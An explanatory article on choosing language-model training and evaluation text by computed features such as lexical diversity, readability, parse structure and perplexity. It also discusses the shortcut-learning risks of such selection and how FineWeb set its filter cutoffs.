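# Selecting training and evaluation text by measurable features, and the risk of shortcuts

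## What selecting data by text features means

Developers of language models can collect far more text than they can afford to train on. Selecting by text features means keeping or dropping each text based on properties that a program can measure without anyone reading the text, such as its length, the variety of its words or how predictable it is. Developers can use this method to choose both the text a model learns from and the questions they test it on.

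A team might have a billion web pages but a budget to train on only a twentieth of them, or 50 million. At one minute per page, one person would need about 1,900 years of nonstop reading to get through them all, so the team has to choose pages without reading them. A billion pages is not an unusual amount. Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the public web and gives the copies away, gathered 2.16 billion in its October 2026 crawl alone. The supply also keeps changing. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.7 billion addresses that no earlier crawl had visited.

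The team's billion pages are its *pool*, the full collection of candidate texts before selection. A *text feature* is a number or category that a program computes from a text. A *selection rule* is a procedure that uses such features to choose which texts in the pool to keep and how many times to include each. "Keep every page longer than 200 words" is a complete selection rule with one feature and one cutoff. *OPUS* (2026) describes the common form, static selection, in which a function scores every document before training begins and the developer keeps those above a threshold or a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones. The alternative is to score text repeatedly during training, as the model changes. Static selection is easier to run on a huge pool, but its scores don't reflect what the model has already learned.

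*AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) addresses nearly the same problem as the team's. The pool held 553,155,584 documents, and the budget allowed 14,374,266, or about 2.6%. The paper defines a selection rule as a function that takes the pool, each document's features and a budget B, and returns a subset of exactly B documents. The features included length, the share of repeated phrases, labels for topic and format, and *perplexity*, which is higher the worse a language model predicts the text. The training task's existing default was to use roughly the first 2% of the same collection, which is also a selection rule, though one that is hard to justify on its merits.

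*Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* (2025) defines the ideal selection as the subset of the allowed size that produces the best-performing model after training. Finding it directly would require training a model on every candidate subset and comparing the results. This is impossible in practice, because the number of ways to choose 50 million pages from a billion is about 86 million digits long. Developers therefore use a score they can compute from text features in place of model performance, and look for the subset with the highest score. If each page has its own score, they can find that subset by sorting the pages. The selection is then only as good as the link between the score and the model's eventual performance, which sorting does not test.

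A readability formula measures the same thing on every page, but whether a bad score means a bad page depends on the subject. *GneissWeb* (Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) used such a formula to help filter a web collection of 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Hard-to-read pages are often junk, but many pages on science and medicine are hard to read because their subject is hard. A single cutoff for the whole collection risks throwing out good pages along with the junk, so *GneissWeb* set the cutoff by category.

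The effect of selection also depends on which data the team is selecting. *Pretraining data* is the bulk of unlabelled text from which a model first learns, by predicting each token from the ones before it. *Labelled data* pairs each item with a right answer, such as a film review with the word "positive". *Evaluation data* is kept out of training and used to score the finished model. If the team drops short texts from the pretraining data, it changes what the model learns from. Dropping them from the evaluation data changes the test but not the model.

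### From studying one text to filtering the web

Many of the features in use come from research on reading. Standard readability formulas use word length and sentence length. Coh-Metrix, a 2004 program, also measured an English text's vocabulary, sentence structure and cohesion, which is how its sentences connect. Linguists and education researchers could use it to study why one passage is harder to follow than another. It processed only one document at a time, but that limitation matters little for this kind of study.

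Language modelling has a history of choosing training text by a computed score. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) describes Klakow's method, which uses a large general collection and a smaller sample of the kind of text the developer wants. It fits a simple word-frequency model to the general collection, then scores each segment by how much removing it would change the model's fit to the sample. A later method, cynical data selection, builds a training set by repeatedly adding the sentence that most improves the fit to the target text. Builders of web datasets have often used cruder rules that, unlike these two methods, don't require a sample of the target text. Emami Gohari and colleagues recount that the makers of C4, an early public dataset of 160 billion tokens, removed any page with fewer than three sentences and any line without closing punctuation. The makers of some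 recent datasets rely on a single quality model and discard around 90% of their pool.

The Text Characterization Toolkit, a software library from Meta AI, combines the two histories. Simig, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Text Characterization Toolkit*, took many of their measures from Coh-Metrix and made them fast enough for web-scale collections. Researchers usually report one score per benchmark, and the library was meant mainly to help them diagnose which properties of the examples went with success and failure. The paper discusses data selection only briefly. It argues that developers, who already sample some kinds of data more heavily than others, should do so on the basis of measured characteristics. Near its end, it suggests that the toolkit could be "an effective tool for data selection for both training and evaluation", particularly at scale.

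None of the paper's three demonstrations selects training data and trains a model on it, so the paper proposes this use without testing it. Simig and colleagues also urge dataset makers to check, before any training, which text features predict the right answers, because a model may learn to rely on those features instead of doing the task. A feature used to select data could therefore also become a shortcut for the model.

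Teams no longer need to compute all these features themselves. Common Crawl has added GneissWeb's quality and category annotations to its web data, so a team can filter pages by scores that others chose and calculated.

### Shortcuts and spurious correlations

Simig and colleagues mention an example of this risk from natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. For instance, "A dog is asleep on the porch" entails "An animal is resting". In a labelled dataset, the entailed sentences might happen to have an unusual average word length.

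Suppose a dataset has 1,000 sentence pairs, half of them entailed, and the words are short in 90% of the entailed pairs and 10% of the others. A model that answers "entailed" when the words are short and "not entailed" otherwise gets 900 pairs right without using the meaning of any sentence. It would also score about 90% on a test set made from a random fifth of the pairs. On pairs from another source, where half are entailed but word length is unrelated to entailment, it would score 50%, which is no better than guessing.

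The link between short words and entailment is a *spurious correlation* because it holds in one dataset but not in the task itself. The rule "short words, therefore entailed" is a *shortcut*. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, such as real use. Shortcuts differ from ordinary overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on fresh ones from the same source. The usual random split into training and test data cannot expose a shortcut, because both parts contain the same spurious correlation.

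Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with a toy problem. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features could therefore separate the two: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and position. The network learned to use position. It did well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than random guessing when position no longer indicated the answer. Nothing in the training pictures favoured shape, even though people find it the obvious rule. Geirhos and colleagues argue that even very large and varied datasets usually contain many opportunities for such shortcuts, because a systematic bias in how somebody gathered the data remains in a bigger sample.

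Some predictive features are legitimate. Reviews containing the word "fantastic" tend to be positive, and a model that picks up on this has learned something about the word's meaning. The test is whether the feature will still predict the label when people use the model.

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, put that condition into a definition. Their subject is the choice of optimisation algorithms, but the definition carries over to text. Divide the input into two parts, c and s, and call the right answer y. Then c is the *core feature* and s the *spurious feature* if

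- in training, P(y | c, s) differs from P(y | c);
- in use, P(y | c, s) equals P(y | c).

A spurious feature gives extra information about the answer during training but not when the model is used. Shortcut learning is a model's reliance on such a feature.

This definition has a gap because, read strictly, it doesn't count word length in the example as a spurious feature. Somebody who fully understood both sentences would already know whether one entails the other, so word length could add nothing for them, even in the training data. Yet a model may well use word length, because counting letters is easier than working out what sentences mean.

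LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study a case with this structure. The right answer depends only on whether two binary inputs differ, with no noise. A third input matches the answer most of the time, but adds no information once the real rule is known. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that a small neural network under standard training learns the third input first, and exponentially fast. When the third input almost always matches the answer, the trained network is almost always right on examples where they match and almost always wrong on the rest. This happens even with enough data for the network to learn the real rule if the third input were absent. For weaker correlations, the paper has only preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the real rule, without forgetting the shortcut.

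So a feature can mislead a model by being easy to learn as well as by being informative. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) treats this as one of the most canonical cases, where core features determine the answer perfectly in training and spurious features do so imperfectly. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no agreed formal definition of a shortcut feature. Someone building a dataset can sensibly read "extra information" as information beyond what the model has so far extracted from the core feature. Word length then correctly counts as spurious.

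A model can learn shortcuts from pretraining data even though the data has no labels. The next token serves as the answer, and the model can tie it to the wrong property of the preceding text. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, found that language models learn a spurious link between sentence structure and subject area, and that the link sometimes overrides meaning. Asked "Where is Paris located?", a model correctly answered "France". It gave the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense string with the same sequence of parts of speech. A selection rule can also measure sentence structure and sort text by it.

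### How selection goes wrong

A selection rule can fail in three ways that matter here, and none of them need show up in the rule's own scores.

- **It creates a correlation.** If a filter discards long-worded pairs mostly when they are entailed, short words come to predict entailment in the data that remain, even though they did not in the pool.
- **It hides a correlation that a model already exploits.** If the filter removes the very items on which a shortcut gives the wrong answer, the model can go on using the shortcut and no test on the selected data will catch it.
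- **It changes what a score measures.** If developers pick evaluation questions by length, or by how hard some particular model finds them, the score describes performance on questions of that kind, and it can rise or fall with the choice of questions while the model stays the same.

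## Measuring diversity, complexity and predictability in text

Most text features respond to more than the property in their name. A score for word variety also depends on the length of the text, and a readability score depends on whether the program found the ends of the sentences. Someone who writes a selection rule without knowing this can end up selecting for length or page layout by accident. Two short sentences are enough to work several of the measures by hand:

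> The old dog slept on the porch. The children watched the dog quietly.

The passage has 13 words, 16 syllables and two sentences.

### Lexical diversity

*Lexical diversity* is the variety of a text's words. Linguists call each running word a token and each different word a type. The simplest measure, the *type-token ratio*, divides one count by the other:

TTR = types / tokens

"The" occurs four times and "dog" twice, so the passage has 9 types and a ratio of 9/13, or 0.69. A ratio of 1 means no word repeats. The result depends on what the program counts as the same word. If it distinguishes capital from lowercase letters, "The" and "the" become separate types and the ratio rises to 10/13, or 0.77. If it reduces words to their dictionary forms, "dog" and "dogs" become one type and ratios fall, especially in a language such as Finnish, whose nouns take many endings.

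The type-token ratio also ignores how evenly a text spreads its repetitions. Suppose two texts each have 100 words and 50 types. In one, every word occurs twice. In the other, one word occurs 51 times and the other 49 occur once. Both have a ratio of 0.5, though readers would not call them equally varied. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) describes seven dimensions of lexical diversity, including evenness and text length, and no single ratio covers them all.

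The *distinct n-gram ratio* applies the same division to runs of n consecutive words, so it picks up repeated phrases as well as repeated words:

distinct-n = different n-word sequences / all n-word sequences

The passage contains 12 two-word sequences, all different, so its ratio for n = 2 is 1. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024), which introduces a software package called diversity, adds up the ratios for n = 1 to 4, for a maximum score of 4.

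The *compression ratio* measures repetition with an ordinary file compressor such as gzip, which replaces a repeated string with a short pointer to an earlier copy:

CR = original size / compressed size

Highly repetitive text compresses well and gets a high ratio. Gzip only detects repeats within about 32 kilobytes of each other, and its fixed header makes very short texts look incompressible. Tools also define the ratio in opposite directions. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* divides the original size by the compressed size in its formula and results, although its prose describes the inverse. Maurer's (2026) *elfen*, a Python package for computing text features, divides the compressed size by the original. A cutoff copied from one tool to the other would therefore keep the texts it was meant to remove.

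### Text length as a confounder

Suppose the story about the dog goes on for another 13 words:

> The cat sat near the gate. The dog watched the cat and slept.

On its own, this continuation also has 9 types and a ratio of 0.69. The two halves share four words ("the", "dog", "watched" and "slept"), so together they have 14 types in 26 tokens, and the ratio drops to 0.54. The style hasn't changed. In general, if two passages each have N tokens and V types, and S of the types occur in both, then

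TTR of the whole = (2V − S) / 2N = V/N − S/2N

A text's type-token ratio (distinct words divided by total words) nearly always falls when the text doubles in length, because almost any two English passages share words like "the" and "of". A rule that keeps pages with a ratio above 0.5 will therefore keep mostly short pages.

In real data, the type-token ratio drops substantially as the sample grows. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) used transcripts of everyday speech in the homes of 20 English-speaking families. A sample of 734,234 tokens had a ratio of 0.026, while the full set of 2,841,873 tokens, from the same families, had a ratio of 0.013. The full set was nearly four times as long but contained only about twice as many different words, roughly 37,000 compared with 19,000.

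Other diversity measures have the same problem. *User Simulation with Large Language Models for Evaluating Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2023) points out that the distinct n-gram score is essentially a type-token ratio for phrases, so it is probably sensitive to length too. In the dog story, the score for two-word sequences falls from 1 to 0.88 when the text doubles in length.

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* shows that length alone can raise the compression ratio, a measure of repetitiveness. It compared 500 news articles, averaging 452 words, with their first three sentences, which averaged 76 words in total. The pooled articles had a compression ratio of 2.62 and the pooled openings 2.37. When the paper cut every text to the length of the shortest version of the same story, both ratios were 2.27.

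Length can even reverse a ranking. In the same paper, the instruction dataset Dolly had a lower compression ratio than another, Open Assistant (2.58 against 2.89), which made Dolly look more diverse. After truncation, Dolly had the higher ratio (2.83 against 2.37). Truncation is a crude fix, because it discards any repetition late in a text, and adding a shorter source to the comparison means recomputing every score.

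#### MTLD and HD-D

Two measures are designed to remove the effect of length without discarding text. *MTLD, vocd-D, and HD-D* (McCarthy and Jarvis, 2010) tested both against older alternatives.

The *Measure of Textual Lexical Diversity*, or MTLD, is the average number of words a text runs before its type-token ratio drops to a fixed threshold, normally 0.72. *Reviews Matter* (2018), a study of fan fiction, sets out the procedure. The program goes through the words in order and updates a running type-token ratio. When the ratio reaches 0.72 or less, the program counts one *factor*, resets the ratio and carries on from the next word. Words left over at the end count as part of a factor, from 0 if none of them repeats up to nearly 1 if their ratio is just above the threshold. The program then does the same from the last word to the first. With N words, F₁ factors forwards and F₂ backwards,

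MTLD = ½ (N/F₁ + N/F₂)

In the original passage, the running ratio is 0.73 after 11 words and 0.67 after 12, so the first factor ends at the second "dog". The leftover word, "quietly", adds nothing to the factor count. The backward pass also finds one factor, so MTLD is 13. The 26-word version has two factors in each direction, so its MTLD is 26/2, which is also 13. Doubling the length of the text lowered the type-token ratio by more than a fifth but did not change MTLD.

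HD-D handles length by imagining samples of a fixed size, usually 42 words. For each type it calculates the probability that a random sample of 42 words from the text contains that type at least once. If type i occurs fᵢ times in N words, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, then

HD-D = (1/42) × Σᵢ [1 − C(N − fᵢ, 42) / C(N, 42)]

The sum is the expected number of different words in the sample, so HD-D is the expected type-token ratio of a 42-word sample. Some programs leave out the division by 42, which changes the scale. The dog story is too short for samples of 42, but with samples of five words the formula gives 0.85 for the first 13 words and 0.83 for all 26. HD-D also distinguishes the two 100-word texts with 50 types each. The text that uses its words evenly scores 0.79, and the one with a dominant word scores 0.51.

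Both corrections work reasonably well for length itself. In the news comparison, HD-D was 0.896 for full articles and 0.892 for their openings. Bestgen (2024), in *Measuring lexical diversity in texts*, examined three datasets of essays and other texts by learners of English and found that indices that reduce every text to a common length solve the dependence on length. But the scores from all of these indices remained sensitive to the setting that fixes the common length. *Combining keyphrase extraction and lexical diversity to characterize ideas in publication titles* (2022) notes that the measures' developers arrived at the defaults, 42 and 0.72, empirically. They calibrated the 0.72 on a corpus that included fiction and nonfiction, so it may not suit forum posts or code. Anyone using MTLD in a selection rule should at least check whether a threshold of 0.70 or 0.75 would select much the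 same pages.

MTLD is still unreliable for very short texts, because its average is unstable when a text has only two or three factors. *PSI-Bench* (2026), which evaluates simulated patients, therefore applied MTLD only to conversations with at least 100 words from the patient. The evidence for that minimum is fairly weak. *Text Complexity Classification Based on Linguistic Information* (2020) traces it to a study of speech by 20 intermediate non-native speakers of English. A 100-word minimum also excludes texts by length, so a rule that uses MTLD needs a separate decision about shorter texts.

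The *moving-average type-token ratio* computes the ratio in every window of, say, 50 consecutive words and averages the results. Bestgen (2025), in *Estimating lexical diversity using the Moving Average Type-Token Ratio (MATTR)*, recommends it for tracking how diversity changes through a long text, but doubts its value as an overall score. Words near the ends of the text count for less, since the first word falls in only one window while a word in the middle falls in 50.

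### Sentence structure

*Syntactic complexity* is how elaborate a text's sentences are. To measure it, a program called a parser links each word to the word it depends on, its *head*. In "The old dog slept on the porch", "The" and "old" depend on "dog", and "dog" depends on the main verb, "slept", which is the root of the sentence and has no head.

*Mean dependency distance* is the average number of positions between a word and its head, over all L links:

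MDD = (1/L) × Σ |position of word − position of head|

Long distances are supposed to indicate sentences that are harder to process, because a reader has to hold a word in memory until its partner arrives. Under Universal Dependencies, a widely used set of parsing conventions, the links in the passage are:

| Sentence | Links and distances | Total |
|---|---|---|
| First | the–dog 2, old–dog 1, dog–slept 1, on–porch 2, the–porch 1, porch–slept 3 | 10 over 6 links |
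| Second | the–children 1, children–watched 1, the–dog 1, dog–watched 2, quietly–watched 3 | 8 over 5 links |

The mean dependency distance is 18/11, or 1.64. *Parse-tree depth* is the largest number of links between any word and the root. It is 2 in both sentences, since "the" depends on a noun and the noun depends on the verb. *Left-embeddedness* is the average number of words before the main verb. Three words come before "slept" and two before "watched", so the average is 2.5.

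These values depend on the parser's conventions. The English models of spaCy, a common language-processing library, attach "porch" to "on" and "on" to "slept". That lowers the mean dependency distance to 1.45 and raises the depth of the first sentence to 3. Both analyses are correct by their own rules, but a cutoff set under one will select different sentences under the other.

Punctuation has a larger effect. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, computed structural measures with and without punctuation. A punctuation mark usually depends on the head of the clause or phrase it punctuates, which may be far away, so counting it can make a structural measure simply track sentence length. In the passage, each of the two full stops is four positions from its verb, and including them raises the mean dependency distance from 1.64 to 2.00.

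Even without punctuation, long sentences can have longer dependency links and deeper parse trees than short ones. A three-word sentence, for example, cannot have a depth above 2. To find out whether a parse measure adds any information beyond length, a team should compare sentences of similar length.

Another structural feature is the *part-of-speech template*, a sequence of word classes that recurs across texts. "The old dog slept on the porch" and "A new bank opened in the village" share only the word "the", yet both run article, adjective, noun, verb, preposition, article, noun. The diversity package counts a sequence as a pattern if it occurs in more than two texts of a collection, and by default returns the 100 most frequent. It can also replace every word with its class and compress the result, which gives a part-of-speech compression ratio. On the truncated news texts, this ratio was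 between 5.38 and 5.63 for summaries by six language models and between 5.18 and 5.25 for the human-written texts, so the models' sentence patterns were more repetitive. Shaib and colleagues also found that models linked sequences of this kind to subject areas.

### Readability

*Flesch Reading Ease* estimates how easy an English text is to read from the average length of its sentences and words. Higher scores mean easier text:

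FRE = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

The passage averages 6.5 words per sentence and 1.23 syllables per word, so it scores 206.835 − 6.6 − 104.1, or about 96, which is very easy. The formula is unstable on short texts. Replacing "quietly" with "calmly" removes one syllable and adds 6.5 points.

The formula does not depend on word order or meaning, so "Porch the on slept dog old the" would score the same as the original sentence. It depends heavily on sentence boundaries. If the program missed the full stop after "porch", the score would fall by 6.6 points. The error can be much larger on a web page, where a 300-word navigation menu with no full stops counts as a single sentence. At 1.5 syllables per word, the menu scores about −225. A filter that drops low scores may remove many pages because of their menus, even if their main text is readable.

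*TexComp* (2012) cites a count of more than 100 published readability formulas and describes the worry that authors will "write to the formula". An author can raise a Flesch score by splitting sentences at every "and", without making the ideas easier. Most of the formulas use much the same measures as Flesch's, but *An investigation into language complexity of World-of-Warcraft game-external texts* (2015) notes that some use the share of difficult words instead of word length.

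### Predictability

To calculate perplexity, a program runs a language model over the text. If p(xᵢ) is the probability the model gave to token i after seeing the tokens before it, and the text has N tokens (here in the sense of words or pieces of words), then

PPL = exp( −(1/N) × Σᵢ ln p(xᵢ) )

If a model gives each token in a four-token text a probability of 1/8, its perplexity on that text is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time.

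Perplexity depends on how the model divides text into tokens. *Bits per byte* avoids this by dividing the total surprise by the size of the text, B bytes:

BPB = −(1/B) × Σᵢ log₂ p(xᵢ) = (N/B) × log₂ PPL

Suppose the four tokens take up 16 bytes. At 3 bits per token, the text needs 12 bits, or 0.75 bits per byte. A second model might split the same text into eight tokens and give the whole text the same probability. Its perplexity would be only 2.8, because it spreads the 12 bits over twice as many tokens, but its bits per byte would still be 0.75.

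Both measures depend on the scoring model and its training data as well as on the text. A model trained on encyclopedia articles will assign low probability to slang, and any model will assign high probability to a text it has memorised. Short documents tend to score worse because a larger share of their tokens has little preceding context.

High perplexity is also ambiguous. Riazhskykh and colleagues treated higher average perplexity as a sign of more diverse data. Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Random Sampling*, used perplexity to measure difficulty but warned that it may mix difficulty with noise. A dense legal argument and a garbled scan can have the same perplexity, and a well-known poem and a cookie notice can both score very low.

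Zhang and colleagues also used a similar feature, *fertility*, which is the average number of tokens per word. Common English words often take one token each, while rare names, misspellings and foreign words break into several. Fertility therefore partly measures how closely a text resembles the data used to build the tokenizer.

### Which features duplicate each other

Zhang and colleagues wanted to order training text from easy to hard, and began with 15 measures. Eight were readability formulas and three were measures of lexical diversity (type-token ratio, MTLD and HD-D). The others were compression ratio, number of tokens, fertility and perplexity. They computed the Spearman correlation between each pair of measures on English web text from CulturaX, a large cleaned dataset. This correlation compares how two measures rank the same documents, with 1 meaning identical rankings and 0 meaning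 no consistent relationship.

- The readability formulas correlated at close to 1.
- The diversity measures correlated at about 0.3 to 0.5.
- Perplexity and fertility had correlations near zero with most other measures.

The readability result follows from the formulas' shared ingredients. If two formulas rank the pages in nearly the same order, the best tenth by either one will contain nearly the same pages, so a second formula adds almost nothing. Including several formulas can also do harm, because a rule that averages all 15 measures with equal weights would take more than half of its total score from the eight readability formulas.

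Diversity measures are not interchangeable. If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.3 to 0.5 means that the top tenth of pages by one measure contains only between a fifth and a third of the top tenth by another. A team that replaces HD-D with MTLD would therefore choose largely different pages at the extremes. McCarthy and Jarvis reached a similar conclusion and advised language researchers to use several indices together. In text selection, however, each extra feature adds another cutoff or weight to justify, so it is probably better to choose one measure that corrects for length and then check which pages the others would have kept.

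Zhang and colleagues kept six measures: compression ratio, Flesch Reading Ease, MTLD, perplexity, fertility and number of tokens. These are a sensible starting set for English prose. Number of tokens belongs in the set even if nobody wants to select for length, because without it a team cannot see whether the other features are proxies for length. The study did not test sentence structure, so its correlations don't show whether parse depth would add information beyond Flesch. Both vary with sentence length, so a team should check how much they overlap before adopting a parser.

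A feature's low correlation with other features doesn't show that it is useful, since a random number assigned to each page would also have low correlations. The correlations also depend on the pool. CulturaX had already been filtered by web address and by a set of measured properties, and removing the extremes of a feature can weaken its correlations with others. On raw web pages full of menus and spam, several features might correlate because the junk is extreme on all of them. Recomputing the correlations on a sample of the actual pool takes little effort and avoids relying on someone else's data.

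### Tools and costs

Two general-purpose packages cover most of these features. The Text Characterization Toolkit, from Simig and colleagues, measures 61 features. Maurer's elfen measures 1,061, but 798 of them are counts of grammatical forms such as plural nouns or past-tense verbs.

| | Text Characterization Toolkit | elfen |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical diversity | TTR, MTLD, HD-D | These three and many others |
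| Sentence structure | Left-embeddedness, modifiers per noun phrase, similarity between sentences | Tree depth, width and branching, counts of each type of link |
| Readability | Flesch Reading Ease, Flesch–Kincaid | These two and six other formulas |
| Compression | No | Yes |
| Perplexity, mean dependency distance | No | No |
| Languages | English | 80 for most features |
| Reported speed on a laptop | 20,000 paragraphs in under a minute | 12,032 exam questions in about 15 minutes |

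The speeds are not directly comparable, because the texts and computers differed and elfen computed its full set of features. In a test on 100 short texts, elfen extracted its 1,061 features about 22% faster on average than LFTK, a similar open-source package, extracted 220. Maurer lists the older toolkit among tools that are outdated or no longer maintained, which is a reason to prefer elfen for new work. A team using either would still need a separate program for perplexity and the diversity package for part-of-speech templates.

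These measures take little computing time. On a rented machine with 72 virtual processors, Zhang and colleagues processed 10 billion tokens in 11.5 to 29.4 minutes per measure, and all six measures together cost about $7. Perplexity took only 13 minutes because they used KenLM, a simple model that looks up short word sequences, instead of a neural network. By comparison, training their 0.5-billion-parameter model on the same amount of text took about 84 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. MTLD is practical at larger scales too, since *Reviews Matter* computed it for 28 million chapters of fan fiction, or 61.6 billion words.

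If each of the team's billion pages has 500 tokens, computing MTLD for all of them would take about 20 hours on the 72-processor machine and cost roughly $70. Parsing takes more computation. In Maurer's test, the preparation step, which includes finding sentences and analysing their structure, took 86 seconds for 12,032 exam questions, or 7 milliseconds each. At that rate, a billion pages would take the laptop 83 days, even if no page were longer than an exam question. Simig and colleagues say their toolkit can process a Common Crawl snapshot of 3.1 billion pages in hours when many machines share the work, so a team with a cluster can parse the web. It would take less computation to count words and characters on every page and parse only a random sample, or only the pages that pass the simpler filters.

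The slowest measures compare every text with every other. A set of 50,000 instructions contains 1.25 billion pairs, and *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* estimated that computing pairwise similarity scores for a set that size would take 48 to 800 hours.

### Where the measurements fail

A parser returns a tree for any input, even a price list or a line of Python, and a reader can't tell from the resulting complexity score that the tree is meaningless. Parsers also make mistakes on real sentences, more often when the sentences are long or unlike the edited prose many parsers were trained on. Maurer warns that the tokenizers these tools rely on may work almost perfectly on standard text but less well on dialects and unusual spelling. If these errors raise the measured complexity of one group's writing, a rule that excludes text above a complexity cutoff will remove more of that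 group's text.

Some features rely on *word norms*, which are ratings collected from people, such as how concrete a word is or at what age children learn it. A program averages the ratings of the words in a text and ignores words without a rating. The English concreteness list in elfen covers about 40,000 words, but the French one covers 1,659, so a French page's score may depend on only a few of its words. Simig and colleagues note that coverage can be limited even in English. Recording the share of words with a rating makes it possible to exclude pages where too few words are rated for the average to be meaningful. The choice of raters also matters, and according to Maurer most were well-educated people from wealthy Western countries.

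Leftover markup distorts nearly every measure. Menus, HTML tags and copyright lines repeat across a site, so they raise compression ratios and lower diversity scores even for carefully written text. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* notes that this may affect its own news articles. Programmers reuse names and keywords on purpose, so good code can score low on lexical diversity, and Flesch Reading Ease is meaningless for code. The practical remedy is to strip markup and separate code from prose before applying any cutoff.

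Other languages need their own cutoffs and sometimes their own features. The constants in the Flesch formula come from English, so languages with longer words score as harder even when the text is simple. Chinese has no spaces between words, so every word count depends on a program that decides where words begin. Mandarin often uses word order to express what many European languages express through endings, so Maurer cautions that the same feature value can mean different things. Bits per byte has a similar problem, because the standard encoding uses one byte for an English letter, two for a Russian letter and three for most Chinese characters. If a model predicted Russian letters as well as English ones, the Russian text would have about half as many bits per byte.

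## Turning measurements into a rule for choosing training text

Once the team has feature values for its billion pages, it has to decide which values qualify a page for the training data. The simplest rule is a *one-sided cutoff*, which keeps every page whose value falls on one side of a chosen number. This rule is easy to explain and check, and it applies to each page separately, so the team can split the work across many machines. It suits features for which only high values or only low values are a problem, such as the share of duplicated lines.

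For other features, such as perplexity, both very low and very high values can indicate junk. A *middle band* keeps only pages whose values fall between a lower and an upper limit. The Gopher rules, which DeepMind wrote to filter web text for its 2021 model Gopher, use a band for length. *FineWeb2* (2025) gives this band as 50 to 100,000 words.

A *weighted sum* merges several features into one score:

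score(x) = w₁z₁(x) + w₂z₂(x) + … + wₘzₘ(x)

Here zⱼ is feature j, rescaled so that all the features have the same average and spread, and wⱼ is its weight. A good score on one feature can offset a bad score on another, whereas a series of cutoffs rejects a page for a single failure. The drawback is that someone has to choose the weights, by judgement or with an automated search like AutoData's.

*Ranking within groups* divides pages by topic or format, then keeps the highest-ranked pages in each group. Like GneissWeb's separate cutoffs for each category, this prevents a chemistry page from being rejected just because its subject is hard to read.

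The last form is *random sampling weighted by score*, where pages with better scores are more likely to be selected. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI used this form for GPT-3, while the makers of RedPajama, an open dataset, applied a fixed cutoff to a similar score. Sampling offers some protection against errors in the score because it occasionally lets in pages that the score underrates, but it also lets in some junk.

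### Three rules on one pool

Suppose we can train on only four of the ten documents in a pool. The table shows three ways to choose them by perplexity, using a cutoff, a band, or a ranking within each topic.

| Document | Topic | Perplexity | At most 50 | From 25 to 100 | Lowest two per topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum cookie notice | Science | 10 | Keep | | Keep |
| Encyclopedia entry on whales | Science | 30 | Keep | Keep | Keep |
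| School page on photosynthesis | Science | 40 | Keep | Keep | |
| Lab report on enzymes | Science | 90 | | Keep | |
| Garbled scan of a physics paper | Science | 700 | | | |
| Ticket seller's terms | Music | 20 | Keep | | Keep |
| Concert review | Music | 70 | | Keep | Keep |
| Interview with a drummer | Music | 110 | | | |
| Rap lyrics | Music | 240 | | | |
| Garbled price list | Music | 900 | | | |

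Half of the documents the cutoff selects are boilerplate, and none are real writing about music. The band avoids the boilerplate, but three of its four documents are about science. Ranking within topics balances the subjects but brings the boilerplate back, because the boilerplate has the lowest perplexity in each group. Combining the methods works better here. If the team first removes every document with a perplexity below 25 and then takes the lowest two in each topic, it gets the document about whales, the photosynthesis page, the concert review and the interview.

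None of these rules keeps the rap lyrics, although there is nothing wrong with the lyrics. If documents were sampled at random with weights of 1/perplexity, the lyrics would have a 1.7% chance of being drawn first and the cookie notice would have a 40% chance. Random sampling therefore does not correct for a score that favours the wrong pages.

### How FineWeb set its cutoffs

Builders of earlier web datasets mostly chose their filters by looking at pages. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe a more systematic procedure, which they used for FineWeb, Hugging Face's 15-trillion-token web dataset.

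Penedo and colleagues started with a better and a worse set of pages, which they had obtained by accident. They had tried removing duplicates across 96 crawls, starting with the newest, and this removed as much as 90% of the text from the oldest ones. For one crawl from 2013, they trained models on the remaining text and on the removed text. The remaining text gave worse results and contained more adverts and lists of keywords. They therefore used the version of that crawl deduplicated against all the other crawls as the worse set, and the version deduplicated only against itself as the better set.

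They computed more than 50 statistics on both sets and compared the histograms. For example, pages where fewer than 12% of lines ended in punctuation were much more common in the worse set, so 0.12 became a candidate cutoff. The comparisons produced 16 candidate filters.

Penedo and colleagues then applied each filter to a 2019 crawl and trained models of 1.71 billion parameters on about 28 billion tokens of the result. They trained two models per version, on different random samples, and averaged their scores on eight benchmarks. They chose three filters:

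| Feature of the page | Remove if | Tokens removed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of lines ending in punctuation | 0.12 or less | 10.14% |
| Share of characters in duplicated lines | 0.1 or more | 12.47% |
| Share of lines under 30 characters | 0.67 or more | 3.73% |

Together the three filters removed about 22% of tokens, less than the sum of what each removed separately because some pages failed more than one. The average benchmark score rose by about 1%. The paper's appendix gives the second cutoff as 0.01 rather than 0.1, but *FineWeb2*, which extends the pipeline to other languages, also uses 0.1.

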